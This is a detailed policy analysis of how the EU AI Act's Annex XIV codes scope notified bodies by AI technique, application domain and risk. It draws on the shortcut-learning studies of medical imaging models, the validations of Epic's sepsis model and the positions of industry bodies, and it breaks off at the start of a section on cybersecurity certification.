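MDCG's guidance on medical devices has a rule for choosing between vertical codes and another on how many horizontal codes to assign. Annex XIV has neither, only exclusions that settle some cases. The machine-learning codes exclude generative systems and those based on general-purpose models, and AIH 0401 applies only if no other code does.

Two of the exclusions are circular. AIH 0205, for systems that learn from their environment, leaves out anything that AIH 0401 covers, while AIH 0401 leaves out anything that another code covers. Because AIH 0401 mentions agentic AI, the drafters presumably meant it to cover agents. For any other new technology that learns from its environment, each code applies only if the other does not.

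For an ordinary overlap, such as video and audio, authorities could borrow one of two rules from the coding of medical devices. A device receives an MDS code for every special characteristic that applies, but MDT codes only for its main production technologies. If authorities treated AIH codes like MDT codes, an auditor with the image code could assess the emotion-recognition system as long as video was its main input. If they treated them like MDS codes, the auditor would need the audio code too. The MDS rule seems better because a fault in a minor input can still produce a wrong result, although fewer auditors would qualify.

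MDCG has not settled the matter. Its answers on how the AI Act applies to medical devices appeared in June 2025, five months before the Commission proposed the codes. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on the competence and designation of auditors, but gave no date for them. Those guidelines would be the best place for a rule. The amendments require the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act and product laws fit together, but set no such deadline for guidelines on designation.

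### How the list changed before adoption

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had 31 codes. The Council's presidency shortened the list in March 2026, and machinery came out later.

| Family | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 12 codes, including machinery | 11 codes |
| AIB | 9 codes: three kinds of system for each of three groups of users | 3 codes, one for each kind of system |
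| AIH | 10 codes | 8 codes |

The biometric codes lost the least information. The European Commission had proposed separate codes for systems meant for EU institutions, for police, immigration and asylum authorities, and for everyone else. An auditor needs much the same technical knowledge for all three. A public supervisor also replaces the notified body when a system is for the police or an EU institution, so private auditors would have had little use for six of the nine codes.

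The technique codes changed in three ways. Two codes for logic-based systems became one. The Commission had separated generative systems that handle one kind of data, such as text, from those that handle several and those based on general-purpose models. The final list puts them all under AIH 0301. The code for agentic AI became a code for emerging technologies in general. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency wanted a clearer and simpler structure and a more open last category. The Council counted 14 technique codes before the cut, although the Commission's proposal contains ten.

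The presidency maintained that its changes left the scope and general logic of the codes intact. That is fair for the biometric codes but less so for generative AI, where an auditor that knows only text can now receive the same code as one that can test image, sound and video models. The open category spares lawmakers from amending the list for each new invention, but authorities cannot test an auditor's competence in a technology that does not exist yet. An auditor that has shown competence only in agents could therefore receive a code that also covers later technologies.

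Some governments had asked for larger changes. Germany wanted to delete the annex, along with the paragraph of Article 30 that refers to it, because most comparable product laws leave their codes to be set outside the law. Austria wanted to regroup the techniques into symbolic approaches, subsymbolic approaches (roughly, those that learn from data instead of following written rules) and a third group for combinations and anything else. It argued that a system combining the first two belongs in neither. The final list has no group for combinations, but an authority can require both AIH 0101 and a machine-learning code, which gives more information than a single code for mixed systems would.

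Austria also asked for agentic AI to be removed, since an agent may use one or several techniques and is not a technique itself. The presidency renamed the category but kept agentic AI in the code, which does not resolve this objection. Manufacturers have criticised the technique codes as a whole.

### How the Commission can change the list

Article 30(2) allows the Commission to add codes, withdraw them or move them between categories "in light of technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence". The Commission could move agentic AI into its own category, for example, or split AIH 0301 again by kind of data. The article does not mention rewording a code, but the Commission could presumably withdraw a badly worded one and add a replacement.

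The EU may also need to add vertical codes one day. The recital says that the codes for Annex III "currently" concern only biometric systems. If the EU required an outside assessor for hiring software, authorities would have no code for designating one.

The Commission makes such changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from 27 July 2026, and it renews automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

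France had also wanted the Commission to take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, because a change to the codes could disrupt designations and create legal uncertainty. The final text requires the Commission to consult experts but does not give the Board this role. France's concern was reasonable, because Article 30(2) does not specify what happens to an auditor whose code the Commission withdraws, or whether an auditor with AIH 0301 would have to prove its competence again if the Commission split the code in two.

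Germany's plan would have made changes quicker, since the Commission could have revised the codes without waiting for the Parliament and the Council. That has some appeal because AI techniques change within months. But authorities and auditors need time to find staff for a new code, so the three-month wait is probably not the main obstacle. The limits of the Commission's power matter more. The power covers codes, categories and types of AI system, but does not obviously allow the Commission to add a tie-break or a system of written conditions. Authorities will have to rely on guidelines or their own practice for those.

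That practice has barely begun. After the political agreement on the amendments, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, predicted that designation procedures might start in early 2027 if lawmakers acted swiftly. It argued that they could start only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules. On that estimate, no auditor will hold any of the 22 codes before 2027. In the meantime, notified bodies that use the temporary permission to assess AI in products under their existing designations do not need an AIH code. The authority must have checked their independence and their staff's knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, but it does not have to record those types in codes.

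## Scoping by technique

The argument for scoping auditors by technique is that how to test an AI system depends on how it works. A reviewer can check written rules directly but has to judge a neural network largely by its data and outputs. The AI Act's eight AIH codes are based on this argument. The argument's strength depends on what the Act requires a notified body to test, and on how far the skills for testing one kind of system carry over to another.

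### What a notified body has to test

Outside assessment becomes more intrusive as it goes on. Under point 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the company's technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if necessary.

Under point 4.4, the notified body may ask the company for further evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's do not satisfy it. It therefore needs people who can design better tests. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that notified bodies will also need independent, well-documented data sets for some additional testing. A technique code can attest to skill in designing tests, but it does not provide the data sets.

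Under point 4.5, the notified body may request access to the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request. A reviewer who does not know what can be learned from the parameters would struggle to write that request, or even to recognise that the other tests were insufficient.

If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body must explain in its refusal specifically what is wrong with the data.

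The Act already distinguishes between techniques in Article 10. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, the article applies its data requirements only to the test data if developing the system involves no training. The table shows how the work might differ for three medical programs.

| Step | Drug-dose checker (written rules) | Kidney-failure predictor (table of laboratory results) | Chest-scan program (images) |
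|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the data (4.3) | Check that the test cases include every rule, exception and unit of measurement | Look for missing values, unrepresentative patients and columns that give away the answer | Look for duplicate scans, wrong diagnoses and differences between hospitals or scanners |
| Run tests (4.4) | Try doses just above and below each limit, and cases where two rules conflict | Change one value at a time; compare predicted with actual rates of kidney failure | Try scans from new hospitals and altered scans; compare similar patients |
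| Examine the model (4.5) | Read the rules | Inspect the weight of each column, if the model is simple enough | Trace which parts of the image affect the answer |

A column can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict, for example by recording that a doctor has already referred the patient for dialysis. A good statistician would ask when each value was recorded and would probably find the problem. An image can contain the same kind of clue, but it has no column heading to help an auditor find it.

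*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia in children's X-rays, treats checking for duplicate images as a separate step, because duplicates can change which model comes out best. It also identifies a problem with thresholds, the scores above which a program reports disease. A program may still rank patients correctly at a new hospital but make poor decisions there because its threshold no longer fits. A reviewer who looks only at the ranking would miss this.

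### A fault that high accuracy concealed

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported AI systems that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such systems had learned. They used explainable-AI techniques, which show what in an image influences a model's answer. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they also used generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images. Researchers can use these networks to redraw a healthy patient's X-ray as an infected one and see what changes.

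The systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. They looked accurate at first but failed on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues traced the fault to the way developers had collected the training data, which made such shortcuts very easy to learn. For instance, if the X-rays of infected patients come from one hospital and those of healthy people from another, a model can score well just by telling the hospitals apart.

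Their other finding, which matters more for auditors, is that a test on data from another hospital is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may also work there. An auditor with plenty of medical experience but none with image models might reasonably ask for a trial at a second hospital, see good results and approve the system.

A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examines the data sets directly. It uses "shortcut detectives", neural networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. The researchers certified each detective, then tested how well it separated Covid-19 cases from the rest. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so if a detective that responds only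 to sharpness scores clearly higher, sharpness is a shortcut in that data set.

The method detected shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open data set from computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. The method supports scoping by technique, since a notified body could use it on the data it receives under point 4.3. The result also suggests that people who know the field of use can prevent faults that technical specialists would otherwise have to find.

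### What more recent work adds

The Covid-19 systems are dated, and their failures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. But researchers are still finding the same kind of fault. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists shortcuts that include the make of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks on skin and chest drains in X-rays. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model may learn to recognise patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. A radiologist would see the drain and understand the problem at once. Other shortcuts are too subtle for people to notice, and finding them takes technical methods.

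*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) proposes a test for an auditor that can see only a model's scores. It applies to medical image models that may be judging patients partly by their age. Age is a difficult case because many diseases do become more common with age, so a model that gives older people higher scores may be right. The test uses two statistics:

- ρ is the rank correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. Since none of them has it, a real link between age and disease cannot explain why the older ones score higher.
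- D is the AUC for all patients minus the AUC once age differences can no longer help the model. If the AUC were 0.90 for all patients and 0.75 after this adjustment, D would be 0.15.

Both depend on accurate diagnoses. If some of the older "healthy" patients have undiagnosed early disease, ρ could be high even though the model is working well. The test covers only age, so the auditor would need other reasons to suspect the scanner or the hospital.

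The same work also sets out how to check whether a shortcut survives when developers adapt an existing model. It retrains the last 4 of the 24 blocks in RETFound, a large model for retinal images, and repeats the analysis. An auditor could run a similar check when a company has built its product on another company's model.

Auditors can also misinterpret what they find inside a model. Researchers showed in 2022 that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that a diagnostic model containing such information could use it as a shortcut, but that its presence does not prove the model does so. A reviewer who obtained access under point 4.5 and did not know the difference could conclude that a sound system was biased and reject it.

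This evidence strongly supports requiring someone on the audit team to know how to test learned models, but gives weaker support for a separate code for each kind of data. The two age statistics use only scores, ages and diagnoses, so a statistician who had never worked with images could calculate them and apply them equally well to the kidney-failure predictor. Shortcut detectives and image-tracing methods do require knowledge of image models. The division between written rules and machine learning is therefore much sharper than the one between tables and images.

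### The dispute over data-set testing

For a time, it was unclear whether notified bodies would keep the right to test the data behind AI in regulated products. The original Article 43(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, expressly applied points 4.3 to 4.5 and the retraining rule to these products. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, replaced that list with one sentence that called for an assessment of the quality management system and ended with "set out in Article 17 and Annex VII shall also apply".

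The sentence could mean that the notified body assesses a quality management system under Article 17 and Annex VII, or that it assesses the system under Article 17 and all of Annex VII also applies. BSI (2026), whose Dutch arm is a notified body for medical devices, took the narrower view. It concluded that notified bodies could no longer review or test data sets for AI in these products, and warned that bias and gaps in the data might go undetected. Spain had the opposite worry in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), that the wording could be read as extending the whole of Annex VII to these products.

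BSI has a commercial interest in broader assessments and may have overstated the proposal's effect. The assessment would still have covered the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality. But on BSI's reading, a notified body would have had to judge data quality without an express right to see the data. With the Covid-19 systems, that could have meant approving a model without finding out where its X-rays came from.

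Spain offered three wordings. One restored the old list, one covered only quality management and one combined the two. The Council's presidency chose the combination, and the final law contains the same list of points. In the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), the presidency said it wanted to clarify that the assessment need not cover every element of Annex VII on quality management. The presidency did not mention BSI's concern about data sets, although the change resolved it.

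The outcome strengthens the case for technique codes. Notified bodies may have to inspect training data and run their own tests, so an authority needs to know which kinds of model they can assess. If they only had to examine a company's procedures, experience in auditing management systems would matter most.

### Accreditation by method

Testing laboratories have long worked under scopes that specify their methods. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, a scope typically states what the laboratory tests, which property it measures and which method it uses. A food laboratory's scope might include measuring a certain pesticide in fruit by a certain kind of chromatography. The accreditation body checks that the staff can perform that method and that the results are reliable.

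With a fixed scope, the laboratory must apply for an extension before offering a new method under its accreditation. A flexible scope lets it add methods within agreed limits. The accreditation body approves the laboratory's procedure for developing and validating methods, the laboratory keeps an up-to-date list of what it offers, and the accreditation body reviews the additions later. The food laboratory could add another pesticide without a new application, but could not move from chromatography to DNA testing.

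A flexible scope would suit AI testing, where useful methods appear every few months. A laboratory with a scope for "tests of image models for shortcuts" could introduce the age statistics as soon as it had validated them. It could validate them by training one model with a known dependence on age and another without it, then checking that the test distinguishes the two. The shortcut detectives went through a similar check before the researchers used them on real data sets.

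Notified bodies already have some of this freedom, because AIH codes refer to types of AI system, not methods of testing them. A body with the image code can adopt a new test without asking for a wider scope. The drawback is that the code does not show which tests the body can perform. Two notified bodies could both hold AIH 0204 even if one searched every image data set for shortcuts and the other relied on the company's accuracy figures.

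Accreditation could provide the missing detail. Under EA's preferred approach, a certifier that relies on testing must already meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard, so its accreditation could include a flexible list of AI test methods alongside the legal codes. The codes could then stay broad and stable, but accreditation bodies would need to find assessors who can judge whether a laboratory has validated a new AI test properly.

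### Objections to technique codes

One objection is that techniques change faster than any official list. However, the Commission can amend the AIH codes without a new law, and the open category for emerging technologies covers some inventions in the meantime. A broad code, such as one for image and video, also dates much more slowly than a code for one particular design of neural network. Image models have changed a great deal since 2020, but auditors still have to look for shortcuts and use many of the same ideas to find them.

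Models that handle text, images and sound together are a more serious problem. Combining codes, the usual answer, works for a product that contains separate image and audio models. It works less well for a product built on a single general-purpose model, because only AIH 0301 applies. An authority could still ask for AIH 0204 as evidence that the auditor can test how the product handles images, but the list contains no instruction to do so. As more companies build on these models, AIH 0301 could become as uninformative as the medical device code for software.

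The boundary may also be hard to draw. A model such as RETFound can be adapted to detect many diseases, but it works only with images of the eye, so it probably does not count as general-purpose. A company that built an eye test on it would need an auditor with AIH 0204. A competitor that built the same test on a general-purpose model would need one with AIH 0301, even though both auditors should look for much the same faults.

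The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objects to the technique codes altogether. In February, it wrote that the codes add "unnecessary complexity" and more work for authorities, notified bodies and companies (BDI, 2026). It called the categories unclear, citing AIH 0201, for structured data, and AIH 0205, for systems that learn from their environment. It wanted no new codes until the official AI standards were complete.

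BDI was commenting on the longer draft list. The Council's presidency shortened it less than two weeks later, but both of BDI's examples stayed on it. BDI's criticism of AIH 0205 is fair because that code's wording is ambiguous, and AIH 0201 has a similar problem. If a program measures the intervals between heartbeats, puts them in a table and has a model classify the table, an authority could call this structured data or a signal, and the two codes might lead to different auditors.

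Guidelines with worked examples could settle such cases, as they do for medical devices. Authorities may have to decide on applications before the standards are ready, so waiting for them would be harder to justify. Without technique codes, an auditor that had only examined dose checkers could receive the same scope as one that knew image models.

BDI also proposed that notified bodies with a designation under a product law should be able to extend it through a "gap assessment" covering only what they had not already proved. BSI proposed much the same, but wanted the assessment to include the new codes and the ability to examine training, validation and testing data. BSI's version is more practical, because an authority has to describe a gap before it can assess it. For an experienced medical device auditor, the gap is largely the technical skills that BDI wanted to leave out of the codes.

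## Scoping by application domain

A product-based scope assumes that an auditor cannot judge an AI system's errors without knowing where people use it. A missed diagnosis may do little harm if a nurse examines every patient anyway, but a great deal if nobody else does. A model that works for healthy adults at a clinic may fail in intensive care, so the auditor has to know which patients' data to test it on. Even an accurate alert is worth very little if it reaches the doctor after treatment has begun.

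### What hospital knowledge exposed

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by outsiders on new patients.

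Researchers examined how Epic's sepsis prediction model performed on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the researchers chose a definition of sepsis close to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

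The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Singh traced the gap to two of Epic's choices. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and, as Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". He objected to Epic's definition, which he considered of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

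The model's inputs had a related problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports on a later study whose researchers suspected that some inputs reflected doctors' suspicions of sepsis. For instance, patients do not get blood cultures or antibiotics until they start to show symptoms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model scored 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 53%, barely better than guessing, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

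Finding these faults did not take expertise in advanced AI. The model's first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, which adds up weighted patient data. A reviewer competent in structured data (AIH 0201) could have understood the whole model and still accepted Epic's figures, because the faults lay in what billing codes and antibiotic orders mean in a hospital. A careful statistician might have caught the problem with antibiotic orders by asking when staff record them. The billing codes and the burden of false alarms would have been harder to spot without hospital experience. The Michigan team included doctors, nurses and an engineer.

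Epic told Becker's that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes. If so, the case for domain knowledge is even stronger, because an auditor would have to understand a hospital's workflow to predict whether the model would help there.

### One model in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees and let each site adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each site, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

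| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| AUC, counting each visit once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
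| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second did better at every one. But its performance still depended heavily on the hospital. It did worst at the two academic centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

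The last row of the table reflects a limit that Epic set. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. A reviewer who knew emergency departments would ask how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts, while someone without that knowledge might not realise that Michigan's AUC of 0.82 was calculated without almost a third of the patients with sepsis.

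Even the choice of accuracy measure depends on how staff respond to alerts. Emory's AUC was 0.90 when each visit counted once, but 0.76 when every score during the stay counted separately. The per-visit figure suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watch list after one alert, while the per-score figure suits one where staff respond to each alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively. It also cites external validations of Epic's first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

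The definition of sepsis is also open to question. Wong and Currey's team used Sepsis-3, a standard set of clinical criteria, in a form that counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out cases that doctors never treated. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, a warning 1.9 hours before onset looks less useful. But the model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, so doctors seem to act later in practice than they recommend when reading about a case.

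A product code does not guarantee any of this knowledge, since an auditor could hold both AIP 0111 and MDA 0315 without having seen a sepsis model. Notified bodies for medical devices can get it from the outside clinicians that device law requires. In a sector without such a rule, an auditor who holds the product code might know only the sector's paperwork.

### Team-NB's case for the software codes

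Team-NB has long argued that its members' existing designations should cover AI. Its *European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) opposed letting one notified body assess the AI in a device while another assessed the rest, because the AI specialists would not know what makes a medical device safe. The sepsis model supports this objection, since an AI specialist working alone could easily have tested it against the billing codes and confirmed Epic's figures.

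In *The designation of notified bodies under the upcoming Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Team-NB accepted that assessing AI takes additional technical expertise, because AI relies on statistics and probabilities while conventional device software mostly follows fixed rules. But it rejected a complete new designation, fearing that manufacturers with AI devices already on the market would have no notified body allowed to process their changes in the meantime. It suggested that authorities could either limit the existing scope of any body that did not meet certain AI requirements or create new AI scopes under device law.

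Team-NB replaced this paper in April 2025, according to the consultancy QbD Group in *New revision of Team-NB Position Paper on European AI Act*. The new paper no longer proposed limits or AI scopes. Instead, Team-NB backed extending the existing software codes to cover the AI Act's requirements, an idea member states were then discussing. It also changed its view of the main difficulty, arguing that notified bodies and manufacturers already had substantial expertise in AI and that the remaining challenges would be "of administrative and legal nature".

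Team-NB had thus gone from proposing a separate record of AI competence to including that competence in a code for all software. The deadline was probably one reason. The Act was now law, its requirements for devices were due to apply in August 2027, and Team-NB thought a full designation might take too long. Extending the software codes would have been quick. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from a German medical technology association, counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices and noted that almost all of them already held the software codes.

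That number also shows the plan's weakness, because a code that almost every notified body holds does not help anyone find a body that understands neural networks. Team-NB did not ask for less scrutiny, so authorities might still have checked each body's AI competence before extending its code, but the code would not have recorded what they found. The 2022 proposal was better in this respect because a written limit would at least have identified the bodies that were not ready.

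Team-NB shifted its position again in May 2026, just after lawmakers decided that the AI Act would continue to apply directly to medical devices. It acknowledged that this decision might make a new designation "unavoidable".

### The interim power in Article 43(3)

Team-NB based its 2025 proposal on Article 43(3) of the AI Act. That article lets a body notified under a product law assess the AI in products covered by that law, if an authority has already checked the body's independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the assessment behind the body's existing notification serves as evidence of this, so the body does not have to pass a new assessment first.

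It is unclear how long this power lasts. The preamble to the amendments limits it to 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself sets only a January 2028 deadline for applying for an AI Act designation, and no date on which the power ends. The requirements for AI in products apply only from August 2028, so under the preamble's limit the power would expire before any manufacturer has to rely on it, and would help only those who want an early assessment. In EU law, an article normally prevails over a preamble. If it does here, a body that applied on time could perhaps keep working while the authority considered its application.

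BSI's objection concerns staff competence, which under the European Commission's *Article 31* includes knowledge of AI and of the Act's requirements. BSI accepted that authorities had already checked independence, impartiality and integrity, but pointed out that they had assessed the staff of medical device bodies on devices, not AI. Many of those assessments took place before the AI Act existed.

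The objection is hard to answer if taken literally. An authority that approved a notified body in 2020 cannot have checked whether the body's staff knew requirements that the EU adopted in 2024. It may not have checked their knowledge of machine learning either, since NBOG's criteria for software reviewers do not mention the subject.

Team-NB has a partial answer, because device law obliges notified bodies to keep their procedures up to date with the state of the art, and these bodies have certified AI devices for years under the supervision of national authorities. An authority that has recently examined the files of a body's AI reviewers has real evidence of their competence. But a body can have plenty of experience that no authority has examined, and Article 43(3) requires the authority to have assessed it.

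A strict reading of the condition would therefore exclude most notified bodies, perhaps all of them, while a loose reading would make it meaningless, since every body with a product designation would pass. Authorities could instead consider which AI systems a body has already assessed and how well. A body that had reviewed twenty programs for reading scans could then assess the chest-scan program, but would need to show further evidence of competence before assessing a medical chatbot.

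### Designation as an extension of scope

BSI proposed treating an AI Act designation as an extension of a notified body's existing scope. Authorities would take the body's independence, governance and documented procedures as given and test only its competence in AI.

This division of the work is sensible because a body's independence does not usually depend on what is inside the product. But some of the old checks would need to be reviewed. A notified body with no ties to device manufacturers might still consult for a company that supplies them with AI models. The body would also need to add entries for AI to its matrix of reviewers.

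The final law comes close to BSI's approach, although it does not call it an extension. A notified body may reuse documents from its product designations, but it must still meet all of Article 31. The unified assessment must avoid unnecessary duplication. This is reasonable as long as authorities do not accept old certificates in place of a test of AI competence, which was BSI's main worry about reusing them.

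BSI and Team-NB both started from the product designation, and the sepsis model suggests they were right to. A body that has worked with hospitals for years has knowledge that an AI laboratory would struggle to acquire. BSI's plan is better because it would also require the body to prove its knowledge of AI, and the new codes would then record the result.

### What domain scope misses

Auditors who specialise in one sector tend to look for the harms that the sector's laws were written to prevent. For medical devices, these are mainly harms to health and safety. In its 2025 paper, Team-NB described fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as an additional focus of the AI Act and asked for guidance on them. An experienced device reviewer might confirm that a triage program is safe for the average patient but not check whether it rates patients who speak through an interpreter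 as less urgent.

Sector auditors can also miss a fault that products in several sectors share. Suppose a company sells one speech-recognition model to the makers of a talking toy, a lift with a voice-operated emergency call and a program that takes notes for doctors. The model often makes mistakes with a certain accent. The toy gives a silly answer, but the lift may fail to call for help and the program may record the wrong drug. The sector determines how serious the fault is, which supports scoping by domain, but three auditors would have to discover the same fault separately.

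The AI Act only partly deals with this. Under the July 2026 amendments, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs to comply. Each auditor can therefore learn about the model through the manufacturer. Notified bodies must also take part in coordination activities, where they could compare findings. But the toy's auditor would first have to realise that the lift contained the same model, which product codes don't show.

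Dividing auditors by sector also duplicates expertise. The AI Act has codes for eleven product laws, and if each sector had its own auditors, each would need its own specialists in image models, speech models and other techniques. Team-NB wrote in 2021 that attracting AI experts was the major challenge for manufacturers, regulators and notified bodies, and called for a European initiative because no region or organisation could solve it alone. That call is hard to reconcile with its wish to keep AI assessment within each sector. In its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), Team-NB complained of the rising cost of keeping specialists qualified and questioned whether the qualification rules needed to be so detailed. Sharing specialists between sectors would also cut that cost. A notified body with several product designations can already do so, but one that works only on medical devices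 has no colleagues in other sectors to share them with.

Finally, some uses of AI have no sector auditors. The EU could build on existing designations for toys and medical devices, but no product law covered emotion recognition or the other biometric systems, so it had to write new codes for them. Authorities will have no earlier designations in the field to draw on when they judge applicants for those codes. For most other sensitive uses, the Act does not require an outside auditor. According to the preamble to the amendments, biased tools for assessing applications for public permits and licences could in effect shut certain groups out of public services. No notified body is designated for permits, so a city that wanted an independent audit of such a tool would have to choose an auditor by technique, or pair people who know how permit offices work with someone who can test the model.

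## Scoping by risk

An authority that limits an auditor's scope by risk would usually exclude only the most dangerous products. MDCG rejects this approach for medical devices, where class III is the highest risk class. It calls the condition "excluding class III devices" unsuitable, using the example of a notified body for orthopaedic implants (MDN 1102).

### Why MDCG rejects limits by risk class

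MDCG reasons that a scope should follow from what the notified body's staff are qualified to do. A condition should exclude devices for which the body lacks competent staff or suitable procedures, and excluding "class III" devices does not identify what knowledge the staff lack. The authority must instead look at the staff's qualifications and work out which devices they cover. MDCG suggests that the resulting condition might be "including only orthopaedic plates and screws", with a further exclusion for implants in or on the spine.

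An authority can check a condition like this by asking whether a reviewer has assessed bone plates before and knows how they bend, crack or work loose. It can't do the same for class II as a whole, because the class includes thousands of unrelated products.

The argument also holds for AI, perhaps more strongly. As Jacobs and colleagues note, software belongs in class III if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm, so its class doesn't depend on how the program works. A drug-dose checker that follows written rules could be in class III because an overdose can kill, while a neural network that grades acne would probably be in a lower class. An auditor whose scope is limited by "excluding class III devices" could not assess the checker, even though it could read the rules line by line, but could assess the network, which is much harder to test.

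Limiting auditors' competence by the AI Act's own risk tiers would be useless. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, so every system that a notified body assesses under the Act is in the same tier. The chest-scan program and an emotion-recognition system, for example, would get the same risk code. Annex XIV contains no risk codes.

MDCG's reasoning leaves some room for class limits, because it also accepts missing procedures as grounds for a condition, and procedures vary by class. In the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, a class III device goes through either a full assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation, or an examination of a sample device followed by checks on the finished products. For lower classes, only parts of the full assessment apply. A notified body that has never set up the full procedure has a good reason to decline class III devices,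 which might explain the class limits in RISE's scope. Even then, the authority could name the missing procedure, which would be more informative to manufacturers than the class.

### What a risk level decides

In EU product law, the risk level mainly determines whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor and how much the assessor examines. Under the European Commission's handbook on product rules, which Jacobs and colleagues cite, lawmakers should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. Jacobs and colleagues' mapping of the law on personal protective equipment shows how this works. The products in the table are everyday examples.

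| Category | Illustration | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Gardening gloves | The manufacturer does it alone |
| II | Bicycle helmet | A notified body examines the design; the manufacturer checks that production matches it |
| III | Climbing harness | A notified body examines the design, and then either supervises product checks at random intervals or assesses quality assurance in production |

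Gas masks and harnesses are both in Category III, but someone who tests harnesses by dropping weights on them would not necessarily know how to test a filter against chlorine. Although the category determines how much work the notified body does, what its staff need to know depends on the product.

The AI Act grades risk less finely. Since July 2026, the same points of Annex VII have applied whenever a notified body assesses a product with high-risk AI, whatever the product's class. A notified body may choose to test a cancer program more thoroughly than a less critical device, but the Act does not require this.

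### Security laboratories and skilled attackers

The best counter-example to MDCG's argument comes from cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, an EU scheme for certifying the security of products such as bank cards and payment terminals. The scheme uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. Laboratories test the products and certification bodies issue the certificates, and manufacturers may not assess their own products.

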